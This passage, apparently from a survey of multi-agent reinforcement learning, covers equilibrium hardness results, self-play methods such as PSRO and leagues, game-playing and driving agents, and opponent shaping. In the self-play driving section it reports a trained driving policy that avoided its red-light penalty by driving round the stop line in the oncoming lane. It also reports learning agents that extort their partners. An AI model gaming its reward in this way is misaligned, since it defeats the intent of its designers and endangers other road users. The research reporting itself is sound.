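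Agents whose policies have memory could punish such a deviation, so a second proof adds a third agent that advises one of the others to change its action. The third agent earns whatever the advised agent would have gained by following the advice. It can always earn at least zero, so the others cannot punish it.

V-learning's final policy is consistent with these results. The policy can be exponentially long when written as a list of joint policies in which agents act independently, and the proofs cover only shorter lists. Foster and colleagues also note that earlier work achieved low regret against a weaker comparison, the best fixed policy that ignores history.

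The hardness results depend on different assumptions. Here $m$ is the number of agents, and "polynomially small" means that the allowed error shrinks as the game grows.

| What is hard | Allowed error | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of a two-agent payoff table | Polynomially small | PPAD ≠ P |
| The same | Constant | Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD |
| Stationary coarse correlated equilibrium from every state | Constant | PPAD ≠ P |
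| The same, but only from the starting states | Proportional to $1/S$ | PPAD ≠ P |
| The same, but only from the starting states | Constant | PPAD ≠ P and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture |
| Low regret, two agents, policies without memory | Polynomially small | PPAD ≠ P |
| The same | Constant | Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD |
| Low regret, three agents, any policies | Polynomially small | No fast randomised algorithm for PPAD |
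| Low regret in an unknown game with many agents | Proportional to $1/m$ | None: the number of queries grows exponentially with $m$ |

The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is that End of a Line stays hard in a version that allows solutions to break a small fraction of the rules. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) still lists the conjecture as unproved.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

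The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many short logical conditions at once. It held that the time needed grows as $2^{\delta n}$ for some constant $\delta > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, take

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

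time. Most rows of the table never used this hypothesis. The two that mention an Exponential Time Hypothesis use a different one, which states that End of a Line takes $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ time, where $n$ is the size of the circuits.

The new algorithms apply to End of a Line, because a program can rewrite the problem's circuits as a 3-SAT problem with a number of variables proportional to $n$. However, they reduce the exponent by less than a factor of $\log n$, and the tilde in the PPAD hypothesis allows for logarithmic factors. The hypothesis is therefore consistent with them, although a version without the tilde would be false.

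Foster and colleagues claim slightly more in their constant-error result than this hypothesis supports. They exclude any running time of $N^{o(\log N)}$ for a game of size $N$, but the hypothesis only supports excluding $N^{(\log N)^{1-\xi}}$ for any fixed $\xi$ between 0 and 1. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) uses this weaker form for Nash equilibria.

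A related bound, on finding an approximate Nash equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the highest available, did lose its original support. Rubinstein describes the proof technique, which turns a 3-SAT problem with $n$ variables into a game with about $2^{\sqrt n}$ actions.

Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the refuted hypothesis with an older one, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is equivalent to 3-SAT having no algorithm that runs in $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ time for any constant $\delta > 0$. Under that assumption, the same construction still rules out running times of about $N^{(\log N)^{1-2\delta}}$ for a game with $N$ actions, so the bound is only slightly weaker.

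### Games with helpful structure

In a Markov potential game, one function $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as an agent's return whenever that agent alone changes its policy:

$$V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s) = \Phi^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s) - \Phi^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s)$$

A team with a shared reward is the simplest Markov potential game, with the team's return as the potential. When agents improve one at a time, each improvement raises the potential, so they cannot cycle as they do in matching pennies. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, cites several proofs that policy-gradient methods converge to Nash equilibria in Markov potential games. In a looser version, the Markov $\alpha$-potential game, when one agent changes its policy, the change in its return can differ from the change in the potential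 by up to $\alpha$.

A potential function makes learning stable but doesn't make the outcome good. The prisoner's dilemma has one, with a value of 0 if both agents cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both defect. Agents that keep increasing this value end up defecting.

Etesami studies the weakly coupled games from the section on independent learners, where other agents can affect an agent's rewards but not its state. For example, a battery's charge depends only on how its owner uses it, but the price of electricity depends on all the owners. Ten batteries with 20 charge levels each have about 10 trillion joint states but only 200 individual states. Foster and colleagues' hard games don't have this structure, because their states record both agents' actions.

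In Etesami's method, each agent observes only its own state, action and reward, and doesn't know its transition probabilities in advance. It learns how often to be in each state and take each action. If the other agents' policies are fixed, its average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, which makes the problem much simpler. The agent adjusts these frequencies after every step. It revises the range of plausible transition probabilities only when it has tried an action in a state once, twice, 4 times, 8 times and so on, so a million tries lead to just 20 revisions.

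Average regret against fixed stationary policies falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors. The agents' average play therefore approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The proof requires that the influence of an agent's starting state fades under every stationary policy, which excludes tasks where a robot can get permanently stuck. Convergence to a Nash equilibrium requires a further stability condition and has no guaranteed rate.

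When agents have opposed interests, the strongest guarantees are for zero-sum games. Some methods for these games use two-speed learning, in which value estimates and policies change at different rates. The table compares the main options.

| Game class and method | Reachable target | Information needed | Growth with the number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with a shared reward, optimistic central program | Best joint policy | State, joint action and reward | Exponential |
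| Two-player zero-sum game, optimistic joint values | Nash equilibrium | State, both actions and rewards | Two agents only; proportional to $A_1A_2$ |
| Two-player zero-sum game, V-learning | Nash equilibrium | State, own action and reward | Two agents only; proportional to the larger action set |
| Any Markov game, V-learning | Coarse correlated equilibrium | State, own action and reward, plus a shared seed afterwards | Logarithmic for a fixed largest action set |
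| Any Markov game, low regret during training | No efficient general method, under the assumptions above | Hard even with full knowledge of the game | Exponential if the game is unknown |
| Markov potential game, policy gradients | Nash equilibrium, possibly a poor one | Each agent's own policy gradient, or an estimate of it | No joint-action table; the rate depends on the method |
| Independent state chains, Etesami's method | Coarse correlated equilibrium; Nash only with extra stability | Own state, action and reward | Polynomial, based on individual states and actions |

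## Training against opponents

The strongest guarantees in the last section apply to two-player zero-sum games, but the methods that achieve them store a value for every state, which is impossible in poker or StarCraft. Agents for such games usually learn through self-play, training against current or past copies of themselves. These copies are about as good as the learner, so its opponents get stronger as it improves.

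Self-play can also cycle without improving. Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors agent learns to beat the version before it. If version 1 always plays Rock, version 2 plays Paper, version 3 plays Scissors and version 4 plays Rock again. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, but version 4 is no better than version 1, and version 3 loses to version 1 every time. Smaller updates don't prevent this, since the gradient learners in matching pennies still spiralled away from equilibrium.

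*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes training against opponents as two loops. The inner loop trains one policy against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop selects the policies in the pool. In plain self-play, the pool contains only the current policy. Some remedies for cycling change the pool, and others change the inner loop's learning rule.

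### Averaging past play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new version is a best response to the average of all earlier versions. The table shows an agent that starts with Rock and keeps its current throw when two are equally good. The last two columns show how much a best-responding opponent could win per round.

| Rounds played | Rock, Paper, Scissors so far | Next throw | Opponent's gain against the next throw | Opponent's gain against the average |
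|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | Scissors | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1, 3, 6 | Rock | 1 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10, 3, 6 | Paper | 1 | 0.21 |
| 46 | 10, 15, 21 | Rock | 1 | 0.13 |

The current policy never improves, because it is always a single throw that an opponent can beat. The average of past policies approaches the equilibrium of one third each, but an opponent's gain against it takes about 6,600 rounds to fall below 0.01. With neural networks, each round is an entire training run. To play the average policy, the agent picks one past version at random before each game and uses it for the whole game. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) instead trains a second network to imitate the average.

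Averaging also works for other learning rules in two-player zero-sum games, as long as both agents' regret per round shrinks to zero. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for solving poker-like games, keeps regret low separately at each decision point and then averages the policies.

Outside zero-sum games, the average of past play may never settle. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 with a game in which each agent has three actions. The first agent earns 1 if the actions match, the second earns 1 if its action comes right after the first agent's in a fixed cycle, and otherwise both earn nothing. Each run of the same action is eventually about 2.15 times as long as the last. The average keeps swinging because the latest action makes up 59% of an agent's history at the end of a run, compared with 33% at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, each run is only three rounds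 longer than the last, so old play continues to dominate the average.

### Growing a population

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced, choose the mixture of past opponents more carefully. The method repeats three steps, which *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) calls complete, solve and expand:

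1. Play all the policies found so far against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Solve that table as a game in which each action is a whole policy, typically for a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy for each agent against the opponents' equilibrium mixture, and add it to the population.

If PSRO starts with Rock alone, the first policy it adds is Paper. The equilibrium of the two-policy game is to always play Paper, so the next addition is Scissors. The equilibrium of the three-policy game is an even mixture, which no new policy can beat. PSRO therefore needs two additions, while fictitious play needs thousands of rounds. If step 2 always selects the latest policy, PSRO cycles like the agent at the start of this section, and if it weights all past policies equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play.

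Larger games can require many more additions, and each addition requires a full training run and more matches. With 20 policies per agent, the table has 400 entries for two agents and 160,000 for four. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies simulating these matches as the method's main use of computation. The method is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. For other games, *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) solves the table for a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium instead.

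### Leagues and exploiters

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league with three kinds of agent. Main agents play against themselves and past members of the league. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters in the whole league. An exploiter can succeed with a single trick that most opponents would easily stop. Once a copy of the exploiter joins the league, the main agents have to learn a defence against that trick.

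Main agents play more games against the opponents that beat them most often. Suppose an agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three past opponents, and the program weights each opponent by the square of the agent's loss rate. The agent then plays 1% of its games against the first, 28% against the second and 71% against the third. This brings old weaknesses back into training, but it doesn't guarantee that the league will find every weakness.

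Researchers at the University of Zurich used a league to train racing drones. Their agents beat a champion-level human pilot in multi-drone races, flying at more than 22 metres per second, and crashed half as often as the best agents trained alone.

### Learning at different speeds

The win-or-learn-fast rule (WoLF), which Bowling and Veloso introduced in 2002, changes an agent's learning rate rather than its pool of opponents. The agent uses the slower of two learning rates while its policy earns more than its average past policy would earn against the current opponent, and the faster one otherwise. In matching pennies, one agent uses the slow rate whenever the other uses the fast one. If the fast rate is four times the slow one and the steps are very small, the policies spiral toward equilibrium. Their distance from it halves every quarter-turn, falling to one sixteenth after a full turn.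 With equal rates, the distance would stay the same. The convergence proof covers repeated games with two agents and two actions each, whether or not they are zero-sum.

Another approach is to make one agent learn much faster than its opponent. In matching pennies, the fast agent soon finds a best response to any bias, so the slow agent loses money whenever it strays from 50% Heads, and this pushes it back. The fast agent keeps switching between Heads and Tails as the slow agent's bias changes. After training, only the slow agent's policy is hard to exploit, so getting such a policy for both players requires a second training run with the roles reversed.

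Two-speed learning can also mean that both agents update their policies quickly but their estimates of later states' values slowly. The payoffs in each state then stay almost fixed while the agents learn to play it. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang's learning rules for zero-sum Markov games, discussed in an earlier section, rely on this difference in speed.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Exploration stabilised learning in matching pennies without moving the equilibrium, but in most games it pulls agents' policies away from equilibrium. Regularised self-play penalises distance from a reference policy, then removes the resulting bias. According to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, DeepNash, DeepMind's agent for the board game Stratego, does this by adding the penalty to the game, training until the policy settles, making that policy the new reference, and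 repeating.

In one version of matching pennies, the row agent wins 3 if both coins show Heads, wins 1 if both show Tails, and loses 1 if they differ. At equilibrium, each agent plays Heads a third of the time. With a penalty weight of 1 and an even split as the reference, the row agent settles at 47% Heads. If each result becomes the next reference, the row agent settles at 37%, then 31%, 31%, 32% and 33%. When the policies match their references, the penalty has no effect, so the policies are an equilibrium of the original game.

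The same penalty appears in magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a policy-gradient method with the update

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \left( \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \alpha\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \frac{D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})}{\eta} \right)$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $\alpha$ is the penalty weight, $\eta$ is the step size, and $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two policies differ. The first term favours high-value actions, the second stabilises learning and the third limits the size of each update. If the reference is uniformly random, the second term acts as an entropy bonus, and a program can lower $\alpha$ over time instead of moving the reference. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*,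 proved that one policy-gradient method approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game without averaging. Under their result, some policy found during training gets close to that equilibrium, but it may not be the last one.

The methods also differ in how they explore and in what theory guarantees:

| Method | Source of exploration | Where theory guarantees an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Random actions while training each best response | Average policy in two-player zero-sum games and potential games |
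| PSRO | The same, against a changing mixture of opponents | Equilibrium mixture in two-player zero-sum games |
| League | Opponent sampling and exploiters | No general guarantee |
| WoLF | A separate rule, such as epsilon-greedy | Two agents with two actions each |
| One fast and one slow agent | A separate rule | Slow agent's policy in two-player zero-sum games |
| Regularised self-play | The penalty or an entropy bonus | Two-player zero-sum games |

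These guarantees assume exact best responses or accurate values, which neural networks only approximate.

An equilibrium policy is also more useful in a two-player zero-sum game, because it guarantees at least the game's value on average against any opponent. In the coordination game from the first section, an agent that plays its part of one equilibrium earns nothing if its partner plays the other. Even in a zero-sum game, if there are three or more agents, two of them can change their policies together and leave another with less than it earned at equilibrium.

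### Ordinary policy gradients catch up

Like MMD, PPO seeks reward and limits its updates, and most implementations add an entropy bonus. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) therefore suspected that PPO had looked weak in hidden-information games only because researchers had tuned it badly. They suspected the entropy bonus in particular, because MMD had worked with a larger one than is usual for single-agent tasks.

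They compared PPO, MMD and a third general policy-gradient method with NFSP, PSRO, a neural version of CFR called ESCHER, and R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash. The five test games were liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In each game, a player can face between 6 and 27 million distinct situations, but the game is small enough that researchers can calculate exactly how much a best-responding opponent would win.

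The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each game, with three runs of 10 million steps per combination. They then ran each of the best five combinations ten more times, for a total of 7,000 runs. The three general methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO did poorly in most of them, although some of its runs found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex. NFSP and R-NaD matched the general methods in a few cases but usually did worse. Direct matches between the algorithms gave a similar ranking.

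This is good evidence that PPO is among the first methods to try, but it doesn't show which approach is best. The general methods started from an entropy setting that had worked for MMD in an earlier study that included two of the same games, while the specialised methods mostly started from their published defaults. The comparison used the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, and preliminary tests suggested that every algorithm was still improving at 10 million steps. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that a newer variant or longer training could change the ranking. The result also doesn't support self-play without regularisation, since all three winning methods used regularisation.

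### Stratego and Generals.io

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, so there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games on the website Gravon in 2022, and Google DeepMind (2022) reported an all-time top-three ranking there. However, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most top players had left the site by then and that the opponents didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players.

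Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos against its own current policy, starting with strong regularisation and large updates, then reducing both together. Reducing the regularisation too slowly left the agent's play underdeveloped. When it fell too quickly, the agent improved rapidly at first but then became predictable and often easy to exploit.

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, earned a bonus for each win and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Training Ataraxos took 163 million games and cost less than \$8,000, whereas training DeepNash took 5.5 billion games and cost an estimated \$3 million at least.

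The match doesn't isolate the effect of training, because Ataraxos also searched ahead before each move. Search raised its rating by 123 Elo points, enough to win about two thirds of games against the version without search. Results from Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side, are more informative about training because the trained network played without search. It won 50-game matches against three of the world's top four players by 29–17, 36–12 and 26–21, with the remaining games drawn.

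The same approach set records in the cooperative game Hanabi, where the zero-sum guarantees don't apply. With all five players searching, it averaged 24.41 points, compared with 23.04 for the centralised PPO described earlier, which did not search.

In 2026, Straka and colleagues used PPO with an entropy bonus to train an agent for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which each player sees only the area around its own territory. The agent trained only against its current policy, without past opponents, human games or rewards for intermediate progress. Random play almost never captures a distant enemy base, so the researchers started training with the two bases close together and moved them apart as the agent improved.

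After a week of training on four graphics cards, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The deployed network used a running average of the parameters from roughly the last thousand updates. From update 4,000 onwards, the averaged network was stronger than the current one by a mean of 65 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 59% of games between them. Averaging parameters takes much less computation than averaging policies, as fictitious play does, but it has no comparable guarantee.

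These victories show that agents trained by current-policy self-play can beat the best human players in large games. Other opponents might still do better against these agents, and ruling that out requires the tests in the section on checking results.

### Self-play on the road

Self-play has also been used for driving, which is not zero-sum because all drivers want to avoid a crash. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in their Gigaflow simulator. One network controlled up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. Each agent had its own randomly chosen reward weights, so some drove cautiously while others ran red lights. No agent could see another's weights, so the policy had to cope with many kinds of driver without a separate pool of opponents.

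A driving policy trained with PPO covered 1.6 billion kilometres during training, in under ten days on eight graphics cards. It beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of their data. In one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

In a separate test, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. Every other road user in that test was a copy of the same policy, with weights that favoured safety, so the figure is weak evidence of how safely the policy would drive among people.

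Later work has had mixed results. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar agents on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Their policies scored 17 to 30 out of 100 on three sets of test routes, where Gigaflow's had scored 92 to 99. The better of their two networks collided with other road users about as rarely as Gigaflow's but broke many more traffic rules. It had learned to avoid the penalty for running a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane, which it did in 16% of the red-light violations they reviewed. Their networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and trained on at most 630 years of driving, compared with 9,500, so this was not an exact replication.

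*DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage in having the policy in training control up to ten other cars as well as its own, even with twice as many updates.

Self-play gives agents no reason to choose the same conventions as human drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty for straying from a reference policy that imitates people. Unlike DeepNash's reference, this one stays fixed, because its purpose is to select a convention. With a reference trained on 30 minutes of human driving, the agent's rate of at-fault collisions when driving among recorded human drivers fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. However, its rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, and the recorded drivers could not react to it.

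## Training agents whose interests partly conflict

Drivers all want to avoid a crash, but they also compete for space on the road. When interests partly conflict, agents that each maximise their own return can all end up worse off than necessary. Researchers usually study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where each agent receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 5 and its partner receives 0.

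### Why independent learners defect

Defecting is the best response in a single round, but over many rounds a policy can depend on earlier moves, and cooperation can then be an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent facing tit-for-tat earns a return of 30 by always cooperating, 26.3 by alternating between defection and cooperation, and 14 by always defecting. If both agents play tit-for-tat, neither gains by switching to another policy.

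Independent learners rarely find this equilibrium. Two untrained agents act more or less at random, regardless of what the other has just done, so defecting earns an average of 3 a round and cooperating earns 1.5. Both therefore learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate cooperation.

Now suppose one agent reciprocates cooperation to some extent. Let $r$ be its probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after its partner defects. If both agents cooperate half the time, the partner's gradient for cooperating more often is $3.5r - 1.5$, ignoring discounting. The partner therefore learns to cooperate only if $r$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43 percentage points.

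Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, did 50 training runs with pairs of independent learners on a version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 a round and mutual defection pays −2. The agents averaged −1.98 a round, even though they had exact gradients and each policy could depend on the previous round.

### Anticipating the other agent's next update

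Foerster and colleagues' alternative, LOLA, maximises an agent's return after its partner's next learning step. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the agents' policy parameters and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their returns. The first agent's update is

$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 \;+\; \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient with step size $\delta$, and the second is the shaping term. The shaping term's first factor, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$, measures how much the first agent would gain from each possible change in its partner's policy. Its second factor, $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$, measures how a change in the first agent's policy would redirect its partner's next step, which LOLA assumes has size $\eta$.

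In the example above, the ordinary gradient for responsiveness is zero, because returning favours more reliably doesn't change how often the first agent cooperates with a partner that cooperates half the time. But each unit of responsiveness adds 3.5 to the partner's gradient, and starting from random play, the first agent gains 3.5 for each unit increase in its partner's cooperation rate. The shaping term is therefore $3.5 \times 3.5 = 12.25$ times the step sizes, so LOLA makes the agent more responsive. The same term lowers the agent's unconditional cooperation, because a partner gains more by defecting against an agent that cooperates regardless.

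In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and received an average reward of −1.06. Their average reward fell to −1.17 when they had to estimate the gradients from sampled play. The table shows the row agent's average reward in a separate test with exact gradients.

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
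| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earns more with LOLA, whatever its partner does. A second-order version assumes that the partner uses LOLA. When this version was paired with an ordinary LOLA agent, both agents earned less than they would have in a pair of ordinary LOLA agents.

LOLA assumes that an agent knows its partner's parameters and payoffs, and its formula is accurate only if the partner takes small learning steps. An agent can instead estimate the parameters from its partner's actions, but this works less well. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that estimated the parameters. Picking up coins regardless of colour would give 50%.

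LOLA also assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which is false when both agents use it. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. Two LOLA agents can move away from a stable point where independent learners would stay. COLA addresses this by finding a pair of update rules in which each correctly anticipates the other. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that LOLA's second derivatives are noisy and that the method considers only immediate effects on the partner's learning.

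### Inferring how the other agent learns

An agent can also learn how its partner learns by observing the partner's behaviour. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives each agent a memory that spans many episodes. The partner updates its policy between episodes, so the history shows how the partner reacts to the agent's actions. The agent maximises its total reward over all these episodes, without access to the partner's parameters or learning rule.

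The main difficulty is giving each action the right credit. A partner typically learns from a batch of $B$ games played in parallel. One action has only a small effect on the partner's update, but the update then affects all $B$ games. Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG, therefore gives an action in game $b$ the credit

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(R_b^{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R_{b'}^{\text{later}}\right)$$

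where $R_b^{\text{now}}$ is the reward from the rest of the current episode and $R_{b'}^{\text{later}}$ is the reward from all later episodes of game $b'$. Suppose a defection gains 2 now, but what the partner learns from it costs 0.5 in each of ten games. The credit is $(2-5)/10 = -0.3$, so the agent learns not to defect. If the method counted only the game in which the defection happened, the credit would be $2-0.5 = 1.5$ and the agent would learn to defect.

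Learning-aware agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only if their training partners included independent learners. When every agent in the group was learning-aware, they all defected. Independent learners matter because they let an agent observe that its behaviour changes what others learn. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives too much weight to the current episode, and agents trained with it defected even in mixed groups.

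In CleanUp-lite, another test environment, two agents pick apples that grow faster when one of them cleans a river. The agents can also freeze each other by zapping. Agents trained with COALA-PG zapped less, shared the cleaning more evenly and earned more reward than agents trained with earlier methods.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the separate group of independent learners. Their agents played half of their 100-round episodes against another learning agent and half against randomly generated fixed policies. Having to work out from the moves which kind of partner they faced taught the agents to adapt within an episode, which allowed other agents to shape their behavior. The agents learned to cooperate with an ordinary actor-critic algorithm as well as with a new method designed for the purpose. When the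 researchers told the agents whom they were facing, or removed the fixed policies, the agents learned to defect. The experiments covered only the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, is easier to add to existing training programs. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which replaces an agent's advantage in PPO with

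$$A_i^{*}(t) = A_i(t) + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \ne i}\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_i(k)\right)A_j(t)$$

The inner sum measures how well things have recently gone for agent $i$. If it is positive, the agent becomes more likely to choose actions that help the others. Suppose $\beta\gamma = 0.5$ and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 1.5 for its partner. If the inner sum is 2, the modified advantage is $-1 + 0.5\times2\times1.5 = 0.5$, so the agent learns to help. If the sum is −2, the modified advantage is −2.5.

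### When shaping becomes extortion

An agent that can shape its partner's learning may use this to take more than its share. Press and Dyson showed in 2012 how an agent can do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One of their policies cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only its partner defected, 7/26 after only it defected, and never after mutual defection. Against this policy, a partner eventually averages 1 a round if it always defects and 1.91 if it always cooperates, so it has a reason to learn to cooperate. When the partner always cooperates, the extorting agent earns 3.73.

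Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents learn to extort independent learners. When two of these extorting agents meet, however, each one's policy rewards the other for cooperating more, and further training turns extortion into cooperation. The researchers use this to explain LOLA's success. LOLA simulates a partner that starts from the real partner's current policy and takes a set number of learning steps. With few steps, the simulated partner still behaves much like another extorting agent. With 20 steps, it behaves like an independent learner, so the LOLA agents try to extort each other and both earn little.

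Shaping can also benefit the agent being shaped. In the LOLA results above, an independent learner earned −1.54 with a LOLA partner and −1.99 with another independent learner. In CleanUp-lite, independent learners earned more with COALA-PG agents than with agents trained by earlier methods, although they did more of the cleaning.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, give a less reassuring example. Their system, DUOS, learned an update rule by trying to maximise an agent's return over a lifetime of 100 matches. The rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and observed moves. Against a copy of itself, DUOS reached 99.8% cooperation. Against an independent learner, it cooperated in 16.4% of rounds by the end, while its partner cooperated in 92.9%. These rates imply that the partner earned about 0.6 a round, less than the 1 it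 could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. When the researchers replayed each lifetime with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the partner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation depended on how DUOS's policy changed over time, not just on the final policy.

The objection is therefore right about partners that learn less well. Cooperation between two learning-aware agents also depends on how they trained. In Chicken, where each player can swerve or drive straight, two methods trained only against independent learners always drove straight. DUOS didn't yield to them, so it mostly crashed with them. DUOS had the highest average score across the five games in the tournament, but in the Coin Game its rule worked like an ordinary policy gradient and did no shaping. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out because they couldn't reproduce its published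 results.

An agent that shapes its partner's learning can earn a high return without cooperating. Evaluations should therefore also measure the partner's return and compare it with what the partner could earn by protecting itself.

### Exploration as a shared good

Agents can also free-ride on each other's exploration. Suppose running a trial lowers the tester's reward by 1, and the result raises each of two agents' rewards by 0.6. One trial gains the pair 0.2 in total but leaves the tester 0.4 worse off. If each agent runs a different trial, both gain 0.2, but either would get 0.6 instead by leaving the testing to the other. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so independent learners would tend to stop exploring. The agents can solve the problem by splitting the loss of 1 from each trial, or by taking turns as long as each stops testing if the other does.

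Economists call this problem strategic experimentation. Bolton and Harris (1999) studied agents that repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one of unknown value, and that see each other's results. Each agent has an incentive to let the others experiment. It also has a weaker incentive to experiment itself, because good early results may persuade the others to experiment too, which produces more information for everyone.

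Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) studied a version in which one success proves that the risky option is good. Suppose the safe option yields a reward of 1 per unit of time, and the risky option yields an average of 2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. If the success rate of a good risky option equals the agents' discount rate, a lone agent stops trying the risky option once the probability that it is good falls to 1/3. Two agents maximising their joint return would continue until it fell to 1/4. When each maximises its own return, they stop at 1/3 in equilibrium, and free-riding can slow experimentation before then.

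Exploration can also harm other agents, as in the earlier coordination games. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out that when one pricing algorithm experiments more, the other has noisier data to learn from. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) let two firms choose how much their algorithms explored, and found in simulations that they tended to choose too much, which reduced their joint payoff. Agents are therefore likely to explore too little when their results are useful to others, and may explore too much when their experiments mainly disrupt others' learning.

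### Pricing algorithms that learn to charge more

Competing sellers face the same kind of dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Here cooperation between the agents harms their customers, and independent learners seem surprisingly good at cooperating.

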